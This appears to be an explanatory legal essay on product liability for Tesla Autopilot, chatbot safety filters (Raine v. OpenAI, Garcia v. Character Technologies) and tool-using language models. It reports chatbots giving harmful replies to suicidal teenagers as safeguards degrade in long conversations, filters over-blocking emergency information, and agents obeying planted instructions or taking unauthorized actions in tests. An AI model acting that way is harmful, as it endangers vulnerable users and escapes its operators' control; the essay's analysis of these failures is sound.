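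In Philadelphia, a car that met the standard and kept to the 45 mph limit would have had to stop before reaching the Hyundai. But the standard will never apply to either of the Fords, because it covers only vehicles built after the compliance date. NHTSA may or may not call it a defect that a 2022 Mach-E has the limitation of not braking for a stopped car at 74 mph, but it will be illegal to sell a car built in 2030 that does not brake for a stopped car in the standard's test.

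The law on defects still applies alongside the standard. The standard covers emergency braking, so Ford could keep the cutoff in its cruise control as long as the emergency system meets the requirements. Under an express provision of the Safety Act, compliance does not protect a maker from ordinary injury lawsuits. Drivers can set the hands-on version of BlueCruise to 113 mph, a speed the NTSB calls "clearly excessive." The standard requires no braking above 90.1 mph, so at those speeds NHTSA would have to prove a defect under the Wheels rule.

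## What did the jury in the Tesla Autopilot case find defective?

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a death on the type of road where its manual told drivers not to use Autopilot. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* proposed three safer designs and criticized the warnings. According to Tesla, the verdict doesn't show which of these arguments the jury accepted, so the best guide to what it found defective is the evidence for each.

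### The crash

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S from Boca Raton to his home near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The trip ended on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road with no center divider, where people often walk or park alongside. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The screen displayed a message that the cruise control would no longer brake.

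McGee was on the phone booking a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-intersection, then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe 66 seconds after the message about braking. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

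The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert.

In the three months McGee owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for ignoring warnings. Each lockout lasted for the rest of the drive, but shifting into park counted as ending the drive. He would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and have Autopilot again after an average of two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout.

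The manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and only for drivers paying full attention. It told drivers not to use it where pedestrians or cyclists might be present. In a separate statement, Tesla described suitable roads as having a center divider and clear lane markings. McGee never read the manual, which Tesla supplied on the car's touchscreen.

### Why the written limit did not end the case

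Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Tesla moved for summary judgment, asking the court to decide the case without a trial and arguing that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the design and warning claims and the request for punitive damages to go to trial, and dismissed the other two claims.

The two dismissed claims were for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. The plaintiffs argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them. Bloom rejected this because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The misrepresentation claim failed because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

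Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers about not watching the road because the danger was obvious. Bloom thought the proper question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. The product's name and Elon Musk's public statements gave a jury reason to doubt that it was. She also cited a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That 7 percent is weak evidence of widespread confusion, but it shows that some drivers misunderstood.

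McGee's knowledge didn't decide the question either. He testified that he knew it was his job to stop at signs but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

Bloom found that the messages on the car's screen were instructions rather than warnings, because they told drivers to hold the wheel without mentioning that they might otherwise be injured or killed. The manual did state the danger, in language that seemed accurate and clear. Under Florida law, as under Georgia's in the car-jack case, a warning claim normally fails if the user did not read the warning. An exception applies if the maker is to blame for the driver not reading it, and an expert had testified that the manual was hard to find on the touchscreen. Tesla later made the good counterargument that McGee had never read the paper manuals for his other cars.

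The manual helped the plaintiffs' design claim because it described Autopilot's operational design domain, and Tesla let drivers use the system outside that domain. Tesla relied on SAE International guidance that lets the driver of a Level 2 car decide whether to do so. Bloom pointed out that Tesla did not leave every such decision to drivers, since Autosteer would not work if the seatbelt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off. She also refused to treat McGee as the only cause of the crash, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause.

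Florida claimants can prove a design defect under either the consumer-expectation test or the risk-utility test. Under a state statute, juries must also consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, in this case 2019. Bloom held only that a jury could find a defect. She did not say how each proposed design would fare under each test, and Tesla's account of the verdict suggests that the jury did not either.

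### Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads

Geofencing makes a feature unavailable outside a set area or type of road. The plaintiffs had good evidence that Tesla could have geofenced Autopilot in 2019. The car could already identify the class of road it was on and limit its speed accordingly, and one of Tesla's own experts admitted that the company could have restricted the system. Cadillac's Super Cruise was already restricted this way, and the NTSB had recommended such a restriction after the Williston crash. The plaintiffs' experts also cited Ford's BlueCruise, but Ford did not release it until 2021.

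In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) replied that only one car, a Cadillac model, had geofencing, while more than 70 models with driver assistance had none. It argued that the Cadillac needed tighter limits because its drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Autopilot followed lane markings that its cameras detected, not a map, and Tesla thought restricting it would deprive drivers of a safety benefit on other roads.

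Tesla also argued that a geofence would not have prevented McGee from speeding or reaching for his phone, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would not have stopped him from accelerating. But with a geofence, he would have had to steer himself. A driver who bends down without steering assistance risks drifting out of the lane, which gives him a strong reason to look up. Bloom accepted similar reasoning from the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore.

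The plaintiffs' case for geofencing is strong under the risk-utility test. Geofencing was available, the car had most of what it needed to support it, and Tesla knew about the danger. The main drawback would have been lost convenience, although a court would also have to count any crashes that Autopilot prevents on ordinary roads.

The consumer-expectation test is less clear. It concerns how safely a product performs, not which features it has. Tesla argued that no ordinary buyer expected a geofence when almost no car had one. That may be true, but a buyer who has never heard of geofencing may still expect a car's automated steering to be unavailable on roads where it isn't safe.

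### Watching the driver's eyes

Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. It detected McGee's hands for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash, even though he was reaching for his phone during that time. Tesla saw this as evidence that the monitoring system had nothing to do with the crash. The plaintiffs argued, more convincingly, that the system measured the wrong thing. Their other expert, Mary Cummings, said that a camera-based system would have detected his inattention better. Tesla acknowledges that four cars had driver-facing cameras at the time, but argues that such a rare feature was neither an industry standard nor something buyers expected.

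Moore also proposed a one-week suspension after each lockout, which would not have required a camera. Tesla objected that McGee might then have had fewer lockouts or had them on different days, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom found this persuasive but thought a jury could still accept Moore's opinion, because McGee would either have kept misusing the system and probably lost access to it, or have paid more attention to avoid a suspension.

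Moore's evidence that suspensions change behavior was mostly undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that this was not an empirical study, but noted that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension. Cummings thought the changes Tesla made in recall 23V-838 would probably have prevented the crash.

Under the risk-utility test, the longer suspension seems easier to justify than the camera because it costs very little and mainly affects people who misuse the system. Tesla's records of 23 lockouts also make it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. The camera would have added hardware, but the four cars that had one show it was feasible.

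Few drivers have settled expectations about how a car should monitor them, so the consumer-expectation test helps less here. The plaintiffs could still argue that an ordinary person would expect a car that had caught its driver 23 times to do more than make him park for a moment.

### Braking for hazards outside the lane

The plaintiffs' third argument was that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it detected the hazards ahead. The car may have had enough room to stop. The recorded video shows that it detected the stop sign from about 200 feet away, and the NTSB calculated for another crash that a car braking hard from 62 mph can stop in about 146 feet. A warning alone would have helped less, because a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels another 136 feet at that speed before braking.

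This argument had the weakest evidence that a safer design was feasible. Tesla said that the car detected the objects in "shadow mode," in which software collects data for future features but cannot steer or brake. In 2019, carmakers designed automatic emergency braking to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but the Tahoe was parked off the road with its side facing the car. Tesla tested the top-rated cars of 2019 and found that none could have avoided the crash. According to Tesla, its lawyers used their opening statement to challenge the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped, and the plaintiffs never did.

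Tesla also argued that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false braking, and said that no evidence at trial contradicted this. Cummings had left the details of a better braking system to Tesla's engineers. The plaintiffs would therefore probably lose this argument under the risk-utility test.

Bloom allowed the argument to reach the jury because the consumer-expectation test does not require an alternative design. The plaintiffs had some evidence of what consumers expected, because Musk had said in 2016 that even if the car could not recognize an object, it would know that something dense was ahead and "it should not hit that." Tesla replied that ordinary consumers could not expect something no car could do. But people can expect more than engineers can deliver, especially when the company's chief executive encourages them to. Tesla's better argument is that McGee was pressing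 the accelerator, and many drivers would expect the car to respond to the pedal.

### The verdict

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, the figures given in Tesla's motion. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports the compensatory awards before the reduction for McGee's share of the fault.

| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
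| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and weak driver monitoring. The inference is plausible because the evidence for both was better than the evidence for the braking argument. The post also stresses that the victims were bystanders. If McGee had sued, his 67 percent share of the fault would have prevented him from recovering anything in most states.

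In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### Two California juries that sided with Tesla

Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In *Hsu v. Tesla*, Justine Hsu said her Model S had swerved into a curb on a Los Angeles city street while on Autopilot and that the airbag had injured her face. In *Molander v. Tesla*, a Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee, and seriously injuring his two passengers. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on.

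Hsu had been driving the car herself, on the kind of street where the manual told drivers not to use Autosteer. That made it easier to blame her than Benavides Leon or Angulo. But the passengers in *Molander* had done nothing wrong either, so the victims' innocence cannot fully explain why the Florida plaintiffs won.

The plaintiffs' arguments probably mattered more. In both California cases, the plaintiffs mainly claimed that Autopilot had malfunctioned and steered the car off course. The *Molander* jury voted nine to three that there was no manufacturing defect. The Florida plaintiffs could concede that Autopilot had worked as Tesla intended, because they objected to where Tesla let people use it and how the system monitored drivers. A driver's bad behavior gives a jury another way to explain a crash blamed on a malfunction, but it helps plaintiffs who claim that the monitoring was too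 weak.

Marketing also seems to have mattered more in the Florida case than in *Hsu*. The Florida jury heard several of Musk's statements about Autopilot. Jurors in *Hsu* said after the trial that Tesla had clearly told drivers the system was not self-driving.

### The appeal

Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858) appears to be still pending. Four business groups, including NetChoice, support the company in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July.

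They argue that the three proposed technologies were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. But by Tesla's own count, one car had geofencing and four had driver-facing cameras. The argument is strongest for braking, because no carmaker had made it work in these conditions. In Florida, as elsewhere, following industry practice is not a complete defense.

The groups also say that Tesla did not have to warn drivers about the obvious danger of distracted driving. The plaintiffs answered in the trial court that people did not clearly understand the danger of relying on Autopilot, partly because of its name and Tesla's marketing. They also argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They denied demanding "a perfect car" and said Tesla could easily have built a "far less deadly one."

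The weak braking argument could jeopardize the whole verdict. Tesla cites Eleventh Circuit decisions that require a new trial if one of the plaintiffs' theories lacked sufficient evidence and nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted. The plaintiffs may therefore have to defend the braking argument, their least convincing one, to keep an award they could perhaps have won without it.

Tesla also says the trial was unfair because the jury heard Musk's statements about what future cars would do and accusations that the company had hidden crash data, although Bloom had found no bad faith.

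The punitive damages may be easier to overturn than the finding of liability. Florida allows them in car defect cases only if the maker showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeals court refused to allow them in a case about another fatal Autopilot crash, describing the technology as state of the art. Bloom treated that case as different because the *Benavides* plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it and that Tesla could have fixed it.

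Tesla argues that even if some punitive damages are justified, state law limits them to three times the compensatory damages it owes after the reduction for McGee's fault, or about $128 million. A limit based on the full compensatory award would be $387 million, well above the $200 million the jury awarded.

The broadest objection to the verdict is that it will discourage safety technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one innovative feature without adding several more, and that companies will keep such features off the market as a result. This concern is reasonable for emergency braking. If detecting an object in shadow mode creates a duty to brake for it, carmakers have a reason to stop collecting data that could make later systems safer.

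The objection is less persuasive for geofencing and driver monitoring. Tesla's manual says the cruise control was "designed for your driving comfort and convenience" and was not a collision avoidance system. A carmaker worried about liability could keep emergency braking on every road and offer Autosteer only where it was designed to work. Some drivers would lose a convenience, and perhaps a safety benefit if Autosteer prevents crashes on other roads, but the restriction would also be a safety feature.

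## When is harmful content that a filter misses evidence of a defect?

The developer of a content filter decides before release roughly how much harmful content the filter will miss, so one missed message is weak evidence of a defect. The evidence is stronger if another setting would have caught the message with few drawbacks. It is stronger still if the filter did flag the message but the company had set up the system to take no action.

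### Score, threshold, action

A typical filter starts with a classifier, a model that learns from labeled examples and gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter flags every message that scores above it. The developer also chooses what the system does after a flag, such as blocking the message, showing a crisis line number, alerting a human reviewer or only keeping a record.

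Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The table compares two settings of the same invented filter.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 (1%) | 49,950 (5%) |
| Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 8.7% | 1.9% |

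The stricter setting catches 40 more harmful messages than the looser one but also flags 39,960 more harmless messages, or 999 false alarms for each additional harmful message caught. A developer that picks the looser setting has chosen to miss those 40 messages, since its classifier could have caught them.

Under the risk-utility test, the stricter setting is better if a miss does more than 999 times as much harm as a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds to a flagged message. If the chatbot only adds a crisis line's number to its reply, a false alarm might cause 5 cents' worth of annoyance, or about $50 for each extra catch. If a person reviews each flagged message for one minute, the stricter setting takes about 850 hours of work instead of 180. If the company calls the police about each flagged message, the stricter setting leads to almost 50,000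 needless calls, which would be intolerable. A developer can set a low threshold for showing the crisis line and a much higher one for drastic steps, so proof that calling the police would have been unreasonable does not show that doing nothing was reasonable.

The proof a claimant needs depends on why the harmful message got through. If the message scored just below the threshold, an expert can run saved messages at a lower threshold and count the false alarms. If it scored near zero, no usable threshold would have caught it, and the claimant may have to propose retraining, which is the hardest alternative design to prove. If the filter flagged the message but no action followed, the classifier worked, and the claimant can criticize the failure to act without explaining the model.

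### What developers disclose and researchers measure

Developers are fairly open about which languages their filters support. In its documentation for Azure AI Content Safety, a filter it sells to other companies, Microsoft lists eight languages in which it specifically trained and tested the filter's models. Microsoft warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to run their own tests. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, a downloadable filter, also lists eight supported languages and reports that the filter wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless English responses in Meta's own test. When OpenAI upgraded its moderation model in 2024, it acknowledged that the previous version had limited support for languages other than English.

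These notices are for businesses that build products with the filters, not for the people who use those products. If a platform relies only on Microsoft's filter for Tagalog content, an injured user's claim would probably be against the platform.

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial filters. All five missed too much implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs, and flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hatred. Changing a filter's threshold cannot fix both faults, so a claimant would need to point to a better classifier or a human check.

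Filters can also perform worse on local varieties of a language. *RabakBench* (Chua et al., 2025) tested eleven filters on messages in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, and in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and found that performance dropped significantly. A developer that advertises an accuracy figure for English may not have tested the variety its customers use.

The main disclosure about long conversations is OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT to avoid harmful replies and uses separate classifiers to check what it produces. According to the post, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations, so ChatGPT might mention a suicide hotline at first and much later give an answer that breaks its rules. The post also said that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious content was and failed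 to block it, and that OpenAI was adjusting their thresholds.

The post gave no failure rate for long conversations. The best available figures are in the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI had published that month. GPT-4o, the predecessor of GPT-5, scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions in a single-prompt test, but 73.5 percent in a multi-turn test. The second test may also have used harder cases, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

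OpenAI later reported that acceptable responses about suicide had risen from 77 to 91 percent and that reliability in long, difficult conversations exceeded 95 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Even a small failure rate would affect many people because ChatGPT has so many users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Multiplying that number by the failure rate would not show how many people received a bad response, because OpenAI tested on deliberately difficult cases. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates for detecting risk that emerges over time.

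### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, the day the company published its post about long conversations. They claim strict liability and negligence for both the design and the lack of warnings.

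Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) mainly concerns OpenAI's response to messages its systems had caught. The parents allege that the moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The parents allege that OpenAI never ended the conversations, alerted them or brought in a human. They also allege that the system clearly missed a photograph from the final night, which it scored at 0 percent for self-harm risk, but their case does not depend on that miss.

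They also cite an OpenAI claim of up to 99.8 percent accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Such a figure can be nearly meaningless when harmful messages are rare. In the example above, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate. The flags on Adam's messages are much better evidence of what the system could detect.

OpenAI could answer that flags are common among heavy users. The parents say Adam sent more than 300 messages a day near the end. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, someone who sends 300 harmless messages a day would have about 21 flagged every week, so a weekly count of 20 would be weak evidence. But the high-confidence flags, the steady rise and the photographs of injuries, which the parents say the system recognized, would together be hard to attribute to chance. An alert that required such a combination could plausibly be a reasonable alternative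 design, and experts could test it on saved conversations.

OpenAI already acted on flags in other areas. According to the parents, ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI said in its August post that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users planned to harm others and could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Privacy is a serious reason, particularly for adults, but a company can contact people other than the police. In the same post, OpenAI said it was exploring messages to a contact the user had chosen in advance.

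The parents also object to changes in ChatGPT's instructions. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with its Model Spec, a published set of rules for its models. The new rules told ChatGPT to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

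The old rule helps the parents as an alternative design because OpenAI had used it for almost two years, which shows it was feasible. But they may be reading too much into it. As they quote it, the rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a boy describing his own despair was arguably not asking for such content. The newer rules also prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the worst replies in the complaint would have broken both versions. The parents argue more convincingly that an instruction to keep talking is dangerous in a system whose safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer.

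The documented limitation matters to the case because the parents argue that no ordinary consumer would expect safety features to degrade in normal use, that OpenAI knew they did, and that it should have told families. OpenAI published the post four months after Adam died, so it could not have warned him. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time," which leaves open how much it knew while he was using ChatGPT.

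Yet the parents also call the degradation explanation "a distraction," probably for strategic reasons. If the case is about degradation, OpenAI can argue that no developer knew how to prevent it. It cannot make that argument about the instructions or the response to flags, which it could have changed at any time. California's *Ault* rule may also help the parents, because it allows evidence of later improvements in strict liability claims. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and reported much better results.

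OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that its lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. They also blamed his "misuse" of the system, according to Booth (2025), in *USA*, and pointed to terms of use that prohibit asking for help with self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company maintains GPT-4o passed mental health testing before release. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

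The misuse argument is the weakest of these. A company that writes rules for conversations about suicide can foresee that suicidal people will use its product, whatever its terms prohibit. The 100 referrals deserve more weight, but they resemble Autopilot's repeated alerts to George McGee. The referrals show that the system detected the danger many times, and a jury could ask why the response never escalated.

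Causation is a more serious problem for the parents. They must show that the design was a substantial factor in the death of a boy who was already at risk. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over similar evidence in the social media cases, where the parties disagree about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes. Earlier vulnerability doesn't rule out a claim, though, especially if the company could foresee that vulnerable people would rely on the product.

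No jury appears to have heard *Raine* yet. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California coordinated it with similar cases, twelve in all, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the central issue in the coordinated cases as whether the developer can be held legally responsible at all. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

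### Garcia: the app's design and the chatbot's words

In the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed over the design of the company's chatbot app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024 following months of conversations with the app's characters.

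Daily Journal reports that Conway denied the defendants' motion to dismiss the lawsuit. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia pursue others, including claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive practices. She also kept Google in the case, partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component of the product.

The distinction is harder to apply to a filter than to an age check. A judge doesn't need to read any conversations to see that an app never asks for a user's age, but does need to look at what a filter missed to decide whether it is adequate. The sensible way to apply Conway's ruling is to treat the chatbot's words as evidence of the defect, and the missing or badly set safeguard as the defect itself. A claimant would then need to show something beyond a single harmful reply, such as a pattern of similar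 replies or a safeguard that would have stopped them.

The January 2026 settlement, on undisclosed terms, also included the company's founders, Google and families in several other states. Character Technologies had already stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Garcia could have offered that restriction at trial as an alternative design, if the rules on evidence of later improvements allowed it.

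### Examining social media one feature at a time

In November 2023, in the federal litigation over social media addiction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected an all-or-nothing approach and examined each alleged defect separately. The companies had wanted her to dismiss everything, and the claimants had wanted her to treat each platform as one defective product.

| Alleged defect | Result |
|---|---|
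| No effective parental controls | Could proceed |
| Weak age checks | Could proceed |
| Difficulty of reporting predators | Could proceed |
| A feed that never ends | Barred by Section 230 |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Barred by Section 230 |
| Timing of the platform's own notifications to encourage compulsive use | Barred by the First Amendment |

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. Gonzalez Rogers asked whether a company could fix each alleged defect without changing what it published. A platform can add parental controls without changing any posts, but to stop recommending certain accounts it has to make a decision about publishing. On that reasoning, a claim that a filter should have removed a particular user's post would probably fail, while a claim that parents had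 no way to switch the filter on might succeed.

The parallel cases in California's state courts reached a jury first. In November 2025, Judge Kuhl ruled that juries should decide whether Meta, ByteDance, Alphabet and Snap had designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025). TikTok and Snap settled with the first claimant, K.G.M., before her trial. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The judge had told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts she saw, so she had to prove her case based on features such as endless scrolling.

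Not everyone affected can use this route. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a state appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health.

### Section 230 and free speech

Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court held that an online service was legally the publisher of its users' posts because it screened some of them, though imperfectly. A service that screened nothing would have faced less risk of liability. Section 230 removed the added risk from moderating, so a platform whose filter misses a user's threat is usually immune in the United States, however poor the filter.

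Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides, but a chatbot's reply is written by the company's own model. During the 2023 arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and would not be protected. Daily Journal likewise reports the view that Section 230 does not protect AI companies in wrongful death cases. OpenAI has still raised the defense in *Raine*. If it argues that its model recombines other people's text, the same reasoning would make almost any author immune.

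The free speech defense is hard to combine with Section 230. If a chatbot's replies are the company's own expression, the First Amendment may protect them, but the company can then hardly attribute them to someone else under Section 230. In *Garcia*, the company's lawyers relied mainly on the public's right to receive speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. But the case was at an early stage, and she accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, so the question would have come up again if the case had continued.

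Some design choices may not be speech even when they determine what people see. In litigation over a California law on children's feeds, a federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. A filter's threshold seems even less expressive than a feed. But an order to block more content would restrict what users can read, so claims about alerts, age checks and human review are safer than claims that a company should have suppressed a topic.

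### Can over-blocking be a defect?

A filter that blocks too much is rarely defective in the legal sense, even if it is a bad product. US product liability generally requires physical harm, and most people whose posts a filter wrongly removes lose only an audience or some income. Section 230 also protects services that restrict material they consider objectionable in good faith, as well as companies that supply filtering tools to others.

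A federal appeals court applied the second protection in *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), when a software company complained that a security program had blocked its product. The same court limited that protection in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), where the filter's maker had allegedly blocked a rival to hurt its business. The EU regulates over-blocking through its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain removals and requires all but the smallest to let users challenge them.

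The case for a defect would be clearest where blocking causes an injury. Suppose a filter stops a chatbot from discussing overdoses at all, and a parent whose child has swallowed pills gets a refusal instead of advice to call poison control. The failure is physically dangerous and foreseeable, and the developer could easily fix it by letting emergency information through the filter. A claimant would have a reasonable argument under either legal test.

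More often, over-blocking matters as a drawback of the alternative design. If ChatGPT ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide, some people would lose the only place where they had managed to raise the subject, and others would learn to avoid the word. The Raines' own complaint cites clinicians who recommended a gentler response than a bare refusal. The chatbot would immediately say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, and direct them to a trusted person or a crisis line. This design would produce false alarms, but each would do little harm.

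### Filters sold as protection for children

A company that sells a filter as protection for children exposes itself to a stricter standard, at least for gross failures. Parents expect the filter to stop obvious material, though not everything harmful, and they may supervise less because they bought it. In the EU, the Article 7 factors on intended users and on products meant to prevent damage both favor a parent whose child's filter missed obvious material.

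The setting should also change with the user. A missed message may harm a 12-year-old more than an adult, while a wrongly blocked page usually does the child little harm, so the looser setting in the example could be reasonable for adults and defective in a product for children. OpenAI acknowledged in its August post that it had historically specified a single ideal behavior for all users and later added protections when it knew that a user was under 18. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age. If so, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have applied a stricter setting to him.

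US claimants can also sue over a company's promise to act against abuse. The anonymous messaging app YOLO told users that it would unmask and ban anyone who harassed others. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the family of a boy who died by suicide after receiving abusive messages alleged that YOLO never did so. A federal appeals court let the misrepresentation claims proceed because they rested on the company's duty to keep its promise. It held that Section 230 barred the product liability claims, so the family could not use them to hold YOLO liable for lacking a better filter.

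Courts do not always separate the two so clearly. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge dismissed a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent investment apps. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claim but let the claimants amend it. A general assurance of safety is probably harder to enforce than YOLO's promise, because a court can test the assurance only by judging how well the company screens other people's content.

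Regulators can act even if no child has been injured. In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and the Los Angeles District Attorney took action against NGL, another anonymous messaging app, which had claimed that its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to minors. State officials have since turned to chatbots, and on October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the allegations resemble those that Meta settled in August.

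## Is a language model that misuses its tools defective if the maker said it might?

Developers of language models that use tools publish how often their models take unauthorized actions or obey planted instructions in tests. No developer has brought all of these rates to zero, so a plaintiff who claims that the model itself should have done better often can't point to a safer design. A claim about what the company let the model do without a check is usually stronger, because ordinary software can restrict those actions. Few such claims have reached a US court, mainly because most of the known victims are businesses that lost data or money.

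### How an agent uses tools

A language model that uses tools works in a loop. It reads the user's request and a list of functions it may call, such as one that searches an inbox or deletes a file. It picks a function and fills in the arguments, such as a file name. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result and either picks another function or reports that the task is finished.

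The model only writes text. Its request to delete a file has no effect until the surrounding software carries it out, and that software could block the request or require the user's approval first. The software may come from the model's developer or from a business that rents the model and builds its own product around it.

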